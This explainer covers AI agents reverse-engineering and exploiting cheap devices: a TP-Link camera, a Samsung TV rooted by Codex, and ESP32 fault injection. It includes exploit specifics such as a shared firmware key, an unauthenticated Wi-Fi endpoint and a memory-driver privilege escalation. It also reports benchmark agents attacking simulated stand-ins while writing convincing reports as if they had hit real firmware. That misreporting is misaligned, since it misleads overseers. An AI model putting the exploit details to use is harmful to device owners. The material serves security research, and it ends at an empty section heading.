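# AI agents hacking cheap consumer devices, and what the demonstrations show about offensive capability

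## Cheap embedded devices and the agents that work on them

Since late 2025, AI agents have analysed, reprogrammed and broken into cheap cameras, televisions, computer peripherals and other small devices, with varying amounts of human help.

An embedded device is a product with a small computer built in for a fixed purpose, such as a camera, a microphone or a television box. Many of these products connect to a network and are then classed as part of the "Internet of Things". *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (Kang, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of connected devices at 21.1 billion in 2025, up from 18.8 billion at the end of 2024. People have long taken such products apart, but language-model agents are new to this work. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, in which it acts, reads the result and chooses its next action. The harness is the software around the model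 that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

### What is inside the product

A cheap camera contains a processor, some memory, an image sensor and a radio. Nearly everything else that makes it a camera is firmware, the software stored on the device. Many cameras and routers run a version of Linux, and their firmware resembles the contents of a small computer's whole disk. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes single firmware images that hold hundreds or thousands of files, such as programs, scripts, settings and web pages. These files depend on one another in ways that are often undocumented. The firmware of a simpler device may be just one compact program.

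A connected consumer product usually includes more than the device itself. *Foundational Cybersecurity Activities for IoT Product Manufacturers* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, lists the usual components. Besides the device, there may be a special hub that links it to the network, a companion app on the owner's phone, and a backend, meaning a remote service that stores or processes the device's data. Under the guidance, a component belongs to the product if removing it would break the product. By that test, many home cameras include the manufacturer's cloud service, and an attacker can start with that service or the app as well as with the camera.

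Manufacturers repair flaws in devices they have already sold mainly by publishing a new firmware image, which the device downloads and writes over the old one. This update mechanism is also a target, because a device that does not check where an image came from will install an attacker's version. Anyone can study a firmware image posted on a public download page.

### Why the protection is often weak

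Cheap embedded devices are insecure largely for economic reasons. According to *The Internet of Things Is Wildly Insecure*, a January 2014 essay on Schneier on Security, chip makers sold cheap chips at slim margins, loaded them with Linux and various other components, did as little engineering as they could, and had little incentive to update the package later. Device manufacturers, often firms whose brand never appears on the finished product, chose a chip on price and features and added little engineering of their own.

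A decade later the work was still split among many firms. *CROSSCON* (2024) distinguishes the makers of chips and modules from the manufacturers who assemble the device and write its firmware, and also lists application developers and system integrators. After four years of conversations with vendors and manufacturers, the security tester Ken Munro (2018) concluded that the most common cause of insecure products was that each firm had either assumed another had dealt with security or never thought about it.

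Devices that share a component also share its flaws. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Bluetooth software kit, used in more than a billion connected devices and 350 million cars, whose flaws let an attacker take over after one action by the user. *AutoFirm* (2024), a study of 6,901 firmware images, found that manufacturers rarely replace outdated software libraries and that known flaws stay in firmware for several years.

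*Beyond Smart Homes* (Rezaei, Bayhan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes more than 15,000 flaws recorded from 2013 to 2024. Different kinds of product from one vendor had more similar weaknesses than the same kind of product from different vendors, probably because of shared code and habits. A company's doorbell is therefore a better guide to its camera's weaknesses than a rival's camera is. Memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space reserved for it, dominate the consumer group. However, that group is weighted heavily toward chips, with 1,108 of its recorded flaws in systems-on-chip, which pack a whole computer into one part. Network cameras also appear in the study's smart-cities group, where flaws in web interfaces are most common.

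Connected devices can stay in use after their vendors stop maintaining them. Kang and colleagues report that users expect a device to last about a decade, far longer than vendors commit to maintaining the companion app, and cite an earlier count of more than two million devices still in use after their official end of life. Buyers can seldom tell how long support will last. For *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, checked the web pages of 184 products and found that 163 did not state how long software support would last. The staff spent at most three minutes on each page, and some manufacturers had put the information elsewhere on their sites, so the figure measures what a shopper would learn, not how long support lasts. Fagan and colleagues note that hardware limits can rule out many security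 changes once a product is on the market, even if the manufacturer is willing to make them. The European Union has legislated in response, and the first recital of its Cyber Resilience Act names widespread vulnerabilities and inconsistent security updates as the problem.

Not every inexpensive device is easy to break into. *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights* (2025), which gathered information on 200 devices, found that large commercial vendors such as Cisco, TP-Link and Huawei generally support automatic updates and block attempts to reinstall older firmware. Updates help only after someone has found the flaw and written a fix, but a well-known brand's camera can still be a much harder target than an unbranded television box at a similar price.

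### How an agent works on a device

Reverse engineering means working out how a finished product functions without its design documents, and it used to require an unusual range of skills. Munro's list for assessing one connected product covers hardware, firmware, radio, mobile apps, web applications and the interfaces between them. According to Bajaj and colleagues, a firmware analyst had to identify the processor design, work out which attached parts an emulator would need to imitate, and recognise the open-source libraries inside, mostly by hand. Confirming that a suspected flaw was real took still more labour. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes that step as largely manual and dependent on expert knowledge of how to run firmware away from its own hardware.

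Automated tools existed, but they left people a lot of checking. *FirmAgent* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a leading code-reading tool on six firmware images. The tool flagged about 54 suspicious code paths per image, of which about 16 were real. These results help in judging a later case, in which a project used an agent to take over five computer peripherals in thirteen hours.

An agent works much as the analyst did. It reads the firmware, or the traffic between the device and its app, and works out what the parts do. It picks an area where a flaw seems likely, such as code that handles outside data, and forms a hypothesis, such as that the device accepts a certain request without a password. It tests the hypothesis and then keeps, changes or drops it depending on the result. Zhang and colleagues see this last step as the main difference from older tools. Conventional analysers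 follow a fixed sequence, whereas a language model can change course based on what it finds. Their own system, in which agents created further agents to inspect particular directories, files and functions, reported 1,802 vulnerabilities with 71% precision, meaning that roughly three reports in ten were false alarms.

False alarms are a persistent problem with these agents, and the remedy is to test what they report. In one example from Bajaj and colleagues, an agent examining real firmware found blank encryption keys in the code and reported a flaw in the device's Bluetooth encryption. The researchers insisted on validation. The agent then saw from captured traffic that the device was not encrypting that traffic at all and that its configuration never activated the suspect code, so it withdrew the finding. When the researchers asked only for a list of vulnerabilities, without validation,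 they got guesses that were hard to confirm and frequently wrong.

Ji and colleagues measured the benefit of running firmware as well as reading its code. They first fuzzed the running firmware, sending it automatically generated inputs to find where outside data actually enters the program. In preliminary tests, fuzzing reached about 90% of these entry points but only 25% of the dangerous operations deeper in the code, so they had a language model read the code onward from the entry points. On 14 real firmware images, the combination found 182 vulnerabilities with 91% precision, while the most productive of the code-reading tools they compared it with found 71 with 33% precision. The method works only on firmware that researchers can run in an emulator, which excludes many products.

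A physical device on the desk gets round that restriction, and it also suits the way agents work. Language models produce many plausible but wrong ideas, and an agent can test them on the device. After each attempt the device replies, crashes, restarts or does nothing, usually within seconds, and each outcome narrows the next guess. Because failed attempts take so little time, the agent does not need to be right often. A cheap device is also affordable to replace if the agent wrecks it, and no security team is monitoring a camera on somebody's bench.

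The agent that Bajaj and colleagues used still needed people to handle the hardware, and it asked them to buy a Bluetooth traffic recorder, suggesting brands and models. The researchers consider validation on physical devices slow. If a bad change keeps a device from starting, the whole loop stops until someone gets the device working again.

### From using a device to spreading through many

"Hacked" can describe very different achievements. Suppose a basement window in a block of flats has a latch that doesn't catch. The faulty latch is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what a system's security should prevent. A way of pushing the frame that opens the window every time is an exploit, a working way to use the vulnerability. A burglar who climbs through into the laundry room has a foothold, limited access from which an attacker tries to gain more. Having the caretaker's keys and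 the power to change the locks corresponds to root access, which is full control of a device's operating system. An attacker can know all about a vulnerability and still never gain a foothold.

For the cases in the following sections, it helps to ask how far up this ladder the agent got:

1. Operating a device as intended. The agent uses functions that the manufacturer provides, such as turning a camera through its official controls. No security has failed.
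2. Understanding undocumented behaviour. The agent works out how the app talks to the camera, or what an unexplained part of the firmware does. An owner who wants to keep an abandoned product working needs this as much as an attacker does.
3. Finding a flaw. The agent identifies a vulnerability, and a test supports the finding.
4. Exploiting it. The agent uses the flaw on a device that the researcher holds. The result may be a crash, a foothold or root access.
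5. Reaching other people's devices. This takes a network path to them, an exploit that works without touching the hardware, and owners whose firmware still has the flaw.
6. Spreading unaided. The attack becomes a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help.

Criminals hijacked other people's devices in bulk long before AI agents could help. A botnet is a group of many hijacked devices controlled by one party. The classic example built from connected devices is Mirai, whose source code became public in 2016, and a recent one is Kimwolf.

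Success at one step of an attack does not imply success at the next, because each step requires something new. The best-measured gap is between crashing a program and controlling it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested agents on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and gave them the manufacturer's fix for each. Eight publicly available models routinely triggered crashes, but only one of them, GPT-5.5, ever ran code of its own choosing, and only on one flaw. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not public at the time, did so on 18. The size of the gap therefore depends on the model, and results from May 2026 go out of date quickly. V8 is also among the most heavily defended programs in everyday use, so the gap is probably smaller on a cheap camera with fewer defences.

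Agents were also much better at gathering information about a known flaw than at triggering it. He and colleagues tested five models on 30 known flaws, most of them in routers, giving them only each flaw's catalogue number, and scored 450 runs. Counting the best of three attempts, agents averaged 13.9 points out of 15 for gathering information, 3.7 out of 20 for getting the real firmware's service to run, and 2.8 out of 20 for triggering the flaw. In 45.3% of runs the agent instead built a simulation, typically a stand-in program containing the same kind of flaw, and attacked that. The resulting reports were often coherent and convincing, even though the real firmware had never run. Some of this was due to a lack of persistence. On one Xiaomi flaw, the agents in 14 of 15 runs assumed that the firmware was unavailable. In the remaining run the agent checked and found it on the company's public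 download server.

Only 8 of the 150 pairings of model and flaw earned near-full marks for triggering the real flaw. The agents had no physical device, so they had to find the firmware and run it in an emulator before they could attack anything. Most of the failures happened at the emulation step or earlier. If someone buys the camera and plugs it in, the agent doesn't need to do those steps.

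## A camera costing under 20 euros: the TP-Link Tapo C200

The first case is a person's project, done with AI help. Simone Margaritelli, who writes as evilsocket, is an Italian security researcher who lists several widely known security tools among his work. He advises people who ask how to start in reverse engineering to buy the cheapest network camera they can find, because it comes with firmware to extract, network traffic to record and a phone app to take apart, and in mid-2025 he did this himself with the Tapo C200.

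In *TP-Link Tapo C200*, published on December 19, 2025, Margaritelli explains that he chose the camera because he already owned several, which cost less than 20 euros each in Italy, and liked them. Other people had reported flaws in the model over the years and TP-Link had more or less fixed them, so he did not expect to find much in the latest firmware. He wanted to see whether he could find anything with AI assistance.

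### What he did and what he delegated

Margaritelli began without AI. He read the code of the camera's Android app and discovered that TP-Link kept the firmware of all its devices in online storage open to anyone, so he downloaded an image for his camera. TP-Link had encrypted it, but other researchers had already worked out how to remove the encryption. He had the chatbot Grok search hundreds of web pages for their findings, and with its help he chose a published tool that decrypted the image.

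The decrypted image held a fairly ordinary Linux-style file system. Margaritelli knew from the app which functions he cared about, such as the web interface and the video stream, and he used Cline, a coding agent, to find the programs responsible for them. He used Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet 4 models at this stage and the next.

Then he had to read those programs. Manufacturers ship software as machine code, without the names that programmers gave to its parts, so a decompiler can turn it back into something like source code, but with meaningless labels. Margaritelli connected a model to his decompiler and asked the model to explain functions that interested him and rename their variables to reflect what they seemed to do. He then had it do the same for the functions they called, following only the branches he wanted. After a few rounds the code read almost like the original, and he mapped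 most of the camera's handling of web requests this way.

Margaritelli came across one flaw, a built-in key, while skimming a program in the decompiler. He does not say whether he or a model first noticed the others. He tested ideas on the camera himself, and does not describe a model testing its own. In a later project, an agent did much more of this work unaided on five computer peripherals.

### What an outsider could do with the flaws

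TP-Link built the same private key into the firmware of all the cameras. Someone who extracted the key from a downloaded firmware image and got onto the same network as a camera could intercept and decrypt its traffic without ever touching the device.

Two memory errors let anyone who could reach the camera crash it without a password. One of the crashes left the camera unresponsive until someone turned its power off and on again.

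Two other functions had no access check. One accepts Wi-Fi settings during setup, but it kept accepting them from anyone afterwards. An attacker could use it to disconnect the camera from its network or, if within radio range, to move the camera onto their own network and intercept the video. Changing the home Wi-Fi password would not shut the attacker out. The other returned a list of Wi-Fi networks near the camera. Public databases record the locations of many such networks, so the list could reveal the camera's location to within a few metres.

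Margaritelli did not try in any depth to use the memory errors to take control of the camera. He said this was because he was unfamiliar with its processor design and had not set out to take control. On the ladder in the previous section, he found flaws and exploited some of them, but he does not report gaining a foothold through them or getting root access.

TP-Link later described one of the memory errors as much more serious. The Spanish cybersecurity institute's record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8065* (2025), gives the original description from December 20, 2025, in which an attacker could only crash the camera. By April 2026, TP-Link's *Security Advisory on Vulnerabilities in Tapo C100, C425 (CVE-2025-14300), Tapo C200* described the same error as a way to run code on the camera and take it over completely.

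But the new text describes a different mistake in the same part of the software, so it does not show that the error Margaritelli reported could have given anyone control.

### How many cameras outsiders could reach

Margaritelli reported that about 25,000 C200s were directly exposed to the internet. He gives no breakdown by firmware version, but running older firmware would not have protected many of them. The public vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists twelve versions vulnerable to the Wi-Fi settings flaw, with build numbers dated from February 2023 to September 2025.

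Most home cameras sit behind a router that blocks unexpected connections from outside, though the 25,000 exposed cameras are exceptions. TP-Link's severity ratings assume an attacker on the same local network. *Zero-Day Flaw in TP-Link Cameras Enables Covert Eavesdropping* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the view of Dahvid Schloss, of the security firm Suzu Labs, on a later flaw in the same model. He thought an intruder who had already got into a home network would not be after the baby monitor. He was more worried about cameras opened to the internet, but considered that setup uncommon in homes.

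Margaritelli tried the network-listing function on one of the exposed cameras, and it returned information without giving him control. He does not say whose camera it was. This is the only test he reports over the internet.

There is little sign that criminals used his findings. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had recorded no exploitation of the Wi-Fi settings flaw as of December 22, 2025, but that was only two days after the flaw entered the public catalogue. The flaw's EPSS score, an automated estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days, was about 0.4% on November 4, 2026.

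### Five months of waiting, and the fixes since

Margaritelli sent TP-Link a full report, with working demonstrations and videos, on July 22, 2025. The company acknowledged it the same day but was still reviewing it a month later. On September 27, TP-Link promised a fix by the end of November, but it missed that deadline. Margaritelli wrote on December 1 and got no answer. He wrote again on December 4, and TP-Link postponed the fix to the following week. He had allowed the customary 90 days plus 30 more. He published his findings on December 19, 150 days after his report, and TP-Link issued its advisory the next day.

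Firmware 1.4.5, which contains the fix for Margaritelli's version of the camera, has a build number that looks like a date, November 4, 2025, so TP-Link may have built the fix more than six weeks before it warned owners. Margaritelli also objects that TP-Link assigns the catalogue numbers for flaws in its own products while advertising that it has fewer numbers than its competitors. His account gives no number for the shared key or the network-listing function, so they do not add to TP-Link's total.

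Since December 2025, owners of the version he studied have been able to use the app to install a fix for the two memory errors and the Wi-Fi settings flaw. CyberInsider recommends that owners who cannot install it keep the camera on a separate network. TP-Link's advisory does not mention the shared key or the network-listing function, so owners cannot tell from it whether the company fixed either.

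The Wi-Fi settings flaw also affected other products. TP-Link added the C100 and C425 cameras to its advisory, and by September 30, 2026 the public record also listed a later hardware version of the C200 as affected. The fix for that version came out on August 18, 2026, almost thirteen months after Margaritelli's report. This fits the pattern that Rezaei and colleagues found across vendors.

People also kept finding new flaws in the camera. TP-Link's *Security Advisory* of June 24, 2026 covers another way to crash the version Margaritelli studied. In August the company fixed two flaws that the security firm OPSWAT had found in the later version, a login bypass and another way to crash it. According to Muncaster, OPSWAT was working with TP-Link as of September 16, 2026 on another flaw, which it rated critical and which could let an attacker take over the camera entirely.

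### What the AI contributed

The study is good evidence that the camera was insecure. Margaritelli demonstrated crashes, and TP-Link confirmed three of his findings and issued fixes. The evidence for the shared key is weaker because it rests on his own account, though he cites a similar flaw in another TP-Link camera.

Margaritelli thought AI sped up the work, but this is harder to judge. He described the rounds of renaming as a collaboration in which neither side would have been as efficient alone. A speedup is believable, especially for the web search and for finding the relevant programs among many files, but he gives no timings for individual stages and did not analyse a comparable camera without AI. "One weekend" describes how the project started and doesn't measure the time saved.

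*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), a controlled experiment, gives some reason for caution. In it, 48 people each analysed two small programs, one with a language model's help and one without. The researchers scored their written explanations and divided each score by the minutes taken. The 24 experts did not improve significantly with a model, although the novices improved a great deal. With so few experts, the study could have missed a modest speed-up.

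Some of the other results bear on Margaritelli's method. Participants who recovered more names and notes by hand tended to understand the programs better, but names and notes recovered by a model showed no such link. Renaming by hand may simply be a sign that someone has thought the code through. Models helped people get through functions containing well-known algorithms up to 2.4 times faster. But they also hallucinated, and some experts did worse as a result, particularly when looking for vulnerabilities.

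Experts' impressions are not a reliable substitute for measurements like these. In the same team's survey of 153 practitioners, 93% found language models at least occasionally beneficial. But participants in the experiment used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are older than the ones Margaritelli used. His model could also work inside the decompiler and follow the code from one function to the next. AI probably saved him time, but how much is unknown.

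His account does not support the stronger claim that AI let him do something he could not have done otherwise. He says he delegated "things I could have done manually and/or inferred myself after some more work". He stopped at the one gap in his skills that he mentions, his unfamiliarity with the processor. This does not show that the models would have failed there, because he had not set out to take control of the camera and never tested them on it.

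People had also compromised this camera more fully before such assistants existed. GCVE (2022) credits Víctor Fresco Perales with finding a flaw that let an attacker take full control of a C200 without a password. A 2023 entry, listed in GCVE's *TP-Link TAPO C200 Firmware 1.2.2 Build 220725*, concerns another secret key shared by all cameras of the model, though exploiting it required physical access. Margaritelli found familiar kinds of flaw, and the public record for the Wi-Fi settings flaw credits two other people as well as him.

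Saving an expert's time can still matter a lot. Margaritelli was looking at this camera for fun, and without AI the project would have taken weeks and might never have happened. If AI halves the work on each device, the same number of experts can examine twice as many devices, whether they mean to report the flaws or exploit them. But the number of people able to do the work grows only if AI replaces some of the expertise, and Margaritelli supplied plenty of his own. He chose the target, knew which parts of the firmware mattered and could tell a real flaw from a false alarm.

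Newer models can replace more of it. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same two programs that Basque and colleagues had used, along with a decompiler and no advice on strategy. Three of the models, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, matched the ten best human performers on each program to within one point out of seven. They took about 11 minutes per program, while the people averaged 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other. Kimi K3 is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it.

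These agents also worked differently from Margaritelli. The people in the comparison kept returning to functions and labelling them, much as he did with his rounds of renaming, while the strong agents jumped around the program, read widely and seldom went back. Their approach worked on programs of fewer than 500 lines, but it requires a model to hold a lot of code at once. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that between 1.9% and 39.1%, depending on the group of programs, were too large even for a model that can take in a million tokens (the word fragments that models process).

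The comparison covers only the reading stage of a project like Margaritelli's. The agents did not have to obtain or decrypt any firmware, pick the important programs out of a whole file system, or check a suspected flaw on a working camera.

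## Agents working on live hardware: a Samsung television and an ESP32 chip

Margaritelli crashed his camera but made no serious attempt to take control of it. *Codex Hacked a Samsung TV* (Phan, 2026) describes an April 2026 experiment that did attempt to take control of a device. Researchers at the security firm Calif had already broken into the web browser of a Samsung television. They asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to turn that limited access into root access, working on the television itself. Codex succeeded, with repeated help from people.

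OpenAI, which makes Codex, was a partner in the project and so had an interest in the result. But Calif published the finished exploit and Codex's report on it, so anyone with the same television can check whether the exploit works.

### What Calif gave Codex

Codex started with the ability to run commands inside the television's browser, which Calif's researchers had obtained by exploiting the device themselves. The operating system limits what the browser may do, so a program running there cannot freely alter the rest of the television.

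They also gave Codex the source code Samsung had released for this family of televisions, including the drivers, which are the parts of an operating system that control the hardware. A separate computer could build programs for the television, send it commands and record its responses. Samsung blocks programs it has not approved, but Calif already had a tool that bypassed the block.

The researchers did not give Codex a flaw or a method. Phan's statement that they "left the route open" is mostly fair, though they told Codex to look either in the device drivers or among publicly known vulnerabilities, which ruled out a good deal of the system. They then required that any candidate flaw exist in the source code, affect a part present on this television, and be reachable from the browser. They also gave Codex basic facts about the running system, such as its version and the drivers visible from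 the browser.

### From the browser to root access

Codex soon settled on one group of drivers. They were running on the television, the browser could open them, and their source code was available. The code contained many references to the chip company Novatek Microelectronics, so this was another case of a brand shipping a supplier's software. Other products might contain the same drivers, but Phan does not report checking any.

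Codex found in the source code that one driver gave any program access to any part of the television's memory. An operating system normally restricts each program to its own memory, and a program that can change all of the memory can rewrite the system's own records. Phan calls leaving this driver open to ordinary programs a serious design error.

Codex tested this discovery before attempting an attack. It wrote one small program to locate memory it could safely alter and another to read and change a value there. The second program worked, confirming that the flaw existed on the television. Until then, Codex had only inferred it from the source code, and the television's software might have behaved differently.

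The system keeps a record of which user each running program belongs to. Codex decided to change the browser's record so that the television would treat the browser as the root user, which has full control of the system. Phan says that nobody suggested this target or explained such records to the agent. When Codex ran the finished exploit, the television reported that the session had root access.

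This exploit was not especially difficult. Attackers often have to divert the operating system's own code, which takes delicate work, but here the flaw exposed so much memory that changing some data was enough. Codex's share of the work was more impressive. It chose where to look, found the flaw, tested it, built the programs for an unfamiliar machine and debugged them there. In the Tapo project, Margaritelli chose where to look and tested his ideas on the camera himself.

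### Where people stepped in

Phan writes that Codex would have gone off track without the researchers' steering, and he reprints some of their messages. In one, a researcher used programming knowledge to spot that a change Codex was making would probably send a loop in the program out of control.

The researchers' other messages were simpler. They told Codex to build and run its programs itself when it tried to leave that to them. They pointed out that it had mistaken another machine's network address for the television's. They also complained when the television froze and when Codex had trouble repeating something it had already done.

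They also had to tell Codex that the television was blocking access to the usual description of its memory layout. Phan thought the session could easily have failed because of this, but Codex found enough of the same information elsewhere on the device.

The published messages are only a selection, so they do not show how much of the work people did. Phan also gives no running time, cost or count of failed attempts. He thinks the project could not have succeeded if the team had left Codex alone with the problem. This is an impression from one project, and Calif did not report a comparison run without human involvement. Still, Calif was working with Codex's maker and had little reason to understate what the agent could do alone.

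Who could repeat the experiment depends partly on the kind of help Codex received. Someone with no security training could have told it that the television had frozen or which machine was which, and a better harness might have made some of those messages unnecessary. That person probably could not have spotted the faulty loop, and might not have known to demand proof that the browser could reach the flaw, which is similar to the insistence on validation that Bajaj and colleagues found so useful. They would also have needed someone else to provide the foothold.

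### What the foothold and the source code saved

To use the flaw that Codex found, an attacker must already be able to run commands on the television. They might gain that access by luring its owner to a malicious web page and exploiting a flaw in the browser. Calif gained its access without Codex, and Phan's account does not explain how.

This missing step can be hard for agents. The television's browser was a version of Chrome, and few of the models that Lee and Brumley tested on Chrome's engine did more than crash it. Old versions are easier to attack, because anyone can look up the flaws that Google has since fixed. Codex might therefore have managed the break-in too, but Calif did not test this. Phan says the next step is for the AI to carry out the whole attack.

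Starting from a foothold is still a realistic test, because systems confine the browser so that someone who breaks into it does not get the whole device, and real attackers have to overcome that confinement too. A criminal who had bought or copied a browser exploit but lacked the skill to go further could use an agent for the rest. Codex went from a foothold to root access only on a television that the researchers held, which is within step 4 of the ladder in the first section.

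Codex also had less work to do because it could read the manufacturer's source code, with the original names in place, while Margaritelli had to work from decompiled code. Samsung had released the source code, so an attacker could have used it too, and having it didn't make the test unrealistic. But we can conclude less from the result about a cheap camera whose maker has published no code.

Agents can sometimes work without source code. The security firm Bishop Fox gave Claude an encrypted firmware image for a SonicWall network appliance. With occasional human input, Claude worked out the encryption from the machine code and decrypted the image. The firm already knew the answer, which was new to Claude, because one of its senior researchers had previously done the same job by hand. Claude worked from a file and did not try to take over a running device. Calif's experiment used a running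 device but skipped most of the reverse engineering.

Calif's tool for getting round Samsung's block on unapproved programs, which is meant to stop intruders from running their own software, also saved Codex work. Without the tool, Codex would have had to defeat the block before it could test anything it had built. Phan lists adapting to this restriction among the agent's tasks, but in practice this meant using a bypass that people had already prepared, which is easier than inventing one.

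### An old television, and no word from Samsung

The television was an older model with an outdated browser and kernel (the core of the operating system), according to a note added to the blog version of the account, Calif's *Codex Hacked a Samsung TV*. A new set might not have this flaw, and its browser might be harder to break into.

Samsung does not appear to have responded publicly. Neither version of Calif's post mentions reporting the flaw to the company, so there is no timeline to compare with TP-Link's five months. An unnamed commenter under the blog post wrote that the flaw was fixed in 2020 and that an update is still available. The commenter offers no evidence and does not claim to speak for Samsung, but the claim fits the software's age.

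If the comment is right, Codex rediscovered a flaw that Samsung had fixed more than five years earlier, and owners who had installed the update were already safe. That would make the experiment less alarming for Samsung's customers. It would change the assessment of Codex less, because Phan says the agent found the flaw by reading the source code. However, the researchers had also asked it to consider publicly known vulnerabilities, and Phan does not say whether this one was publicly recorded. The case is therefore better evidence that an agent can find and exploit a flaw on a poorly maintained device than that it can find a previously unknown one.

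Calif also stopped once it had root access. Phan does not report whether that access would have survived a restart or what an intruder could have done next, such as listening through a microphone. He describes one successful final run on one television and gives no success rate.

### Fault injection and the ESP32

Once the foothold was in place, Codex attacked the television entirely through software. Fault injection, by contrast, targets the chip itself. An attacker briefly disturbs the chip, for example by interrupting its power or hitting it with an electromagnetic pulse, so that it makes a mistake. A well-timed disturbance can make the chip skip a security check, such as the one at start-up that confirms its firmware is genuine.

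That start-up check is called secure boot. According to MITRE's *TID-105*, an entry in a public catalogue of threats to embedded devices, fault injection can also defeat protections against copying a device's firmware. The attacker needs physical access and usually a lot of trial and error.

Agents are suited to attacks that take trial and error, and by May 2026 researchers had used one for such an attack on the ESP32, a chip that costs a few dollars. Bowne and Spindler (2026), in *Infosec Decoded Season 6 #35*, list a piece titled "AI-FI: Giving Claude Code Glitch Skills for Bypassing Secure Boot". According to its one-sentence summary, the researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to reproduce a fault-injection attack that gets past the chip's secure boot. The summary does not cover what people did, how much the agent decided for itself or how often the attack worked. Because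 the attack was a reproduction, the weakness was already known, so the experiment is not evidence that an agent can discover one.

People had broken the ESP32 more than once. A guide to fault injection by datanoisetv lists posts from 2019 and 2020 in which a researcher called LimitedResults attacked secure boot on the first version of the chip. The manufacturer, Espressif, then released a hardened version. *Breaking Espressif’s ESP32 V3* (Delvaux, Mune and colleagues, 2024) describes bypassing its countermeasures. ATRC, the research council behind part of that work, says in *Findings disclosed by EMFI techniques help identify security issues* that a single disturbance defeated both secure boot and the encryption of the stored firmware, and that millions of devices contain ESP32 chips. Espressif's *Security Advisory Concerning Bypassing Secure Boot and Flash Encryption Using EMFI* (2023) confirms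 that an attacker could use the method to load their own code, and points to countermeasures in the company's newer chips.

Repeating an attack is much easier than developing it. The datanoisetv guide estimates that a successful attack can take hours on a chip that someone has attacked before, but weeks on a new target. On a new chip, the attacker has to find out when the check happens and which disturbances produce a useful mistake instead of a crash. Published work can supply much of this information. Software for searching possible disturbances also predates agents, so an agent that repeats a known attack may owe much of its success to earlier researchers and their tools.

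One successful attack is also far from a dependable method. In August 2026, the hardware hacker Joe Grand gave a talk on attacking two families of STM32 microcontrollers. *How to make fault injection repeatable, reliable, and safe* (Laskov, 2026) describes the talk as the summary of three years of research and tool-building. Reliability matters less to an attacker with a box of identical cheap devices, who can lose several, than to a professional recovering data from a customer's only device.

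Better-defended chips cost more to attack. The RP2350, a microcontroller from Raspberry Pi, has detectors meant to pick up this kind of interference. Ledger Donjon, a hardware security team, used a laser to recover a protected secret from the chip (*Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug*, 2026). The attack used about $250,000 of laboratory equipment, and preparing the chip damaged it. An agent might shorten the search, but the attacker would still need access to such a laboratory.

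The ESP32 experiment is part of a wider effort to use language models in hardware hacking. A researcher at the security firm ONEKEY (2023) had ChatGPT help write the software for a home-made fault-injection tool, but a person still had to carry out the attacks. More recently, in *Glitching Edge AI*, van Woudenberg and Velegalati demonstrated disturbances that make the object recognition in smart cameras and drones miss objects or detect ones that are not there. They argue that agents can automate the slow search for disturbances that work. The most ambitious description is Plogas's announcement of a talk set for July 2026, *Agent Smith Gets Hardware*, which promised agents that would investigate a cheap device's hardware and network traffic with no human intervention. Because the announcement was made before the talk, it is evidence only of what the speaker planned.

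Fault injection requires physical access to the device, so it cannot by itself hijack cameras in strangers' homes. But an attacker could buy one unit, defeat the protection on its firmware and look there for flaws or secrets that every unit shares, which could help in a remote attack. The Tapo C200 had such a shared key, although Margaritelli got it from a downloaded image and did not need to open the camera.

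### What the agents could learn from the devices

An agent can write firmware for a small circuit board and load it, but without measurements from the board it cannot tell whether the light is blinking as intended. In *Giving Claude Code a Logic Analyser*, Molloy (2026) connected a measuring instrument to such a board and gave Claude Code the readings. The measurements revealed things that reading the code would not have. This was a harmless check of the agent's own firmware, but an attacker's agent has the same difficulty telling what someone else's firmware is doing.

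The television gave Codex detailed feedback, mostly as text. Its replies showed which drivers were present and which information Codex couldn't access, so Codex could drop ideas that looked good in the source code but wouldn't work on the television. The harmless memory test showed whether the flaw was real. At the end, the television's output showed the new access level, which made it hard to mistake a failure for a success. That mistake was common when He and colleagues gave agents no device.

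A chip under fault injection usually reveals much less. It may carry on as normal, crash or occasionally skip the check. The attacker cannot tell from a crash how to improve the next attempt, so they make many attempts, and any extra information is valuable. Espressif's account of the attack on its hardened chip describes how researchers used the chip's diagnostic messages to find the way in step by step. They did this themselves, before anyone is known to have given the job to an agent, so learning from a device's responses is an old method. An agent can take on the work of reading each response and choosing what to try next, but the summary of the ESP32 experiment does not show how much of that work Claude Code did.

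Because of this difference, an agent is likely to add more on a device like the television, where the responses need interpreting, than in fault injection. Ordinary search software can try thousands of disturbances and keep those that come closest to working, with no understanding of the chip. An agent's main contribution there may be setting up the search and deciding when to change direction. Search software could not have done what Codex did when the television did not provide the memory layout, because finding a substitute took some knowledge of where else a Linux system keeps such information.

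Even with live feedback, Codex made mistakes, such as confusing the television with another machine. If an agent trusts replies from the wrong machine, they are worse than no replies. When the television froze, Codex could learn that an attempt had gone wrong, but not necessarily why. Each freeze also threatened the connection Codex depended on. Phan jokes about an AI repeatedly rebooting the television, but he does not say who restored it to working order.

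Neither experiment measured how much feedback from the device improved the results. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same agent the same task many times with the device and many times without it. Calif's account does show that Codex used the television's responses at several points where the source code alone could not have given the answer. It also shows that people were still reading those responses and correcting the agent when it misread them.

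## Five computer peripherals taken over in thirteen hours

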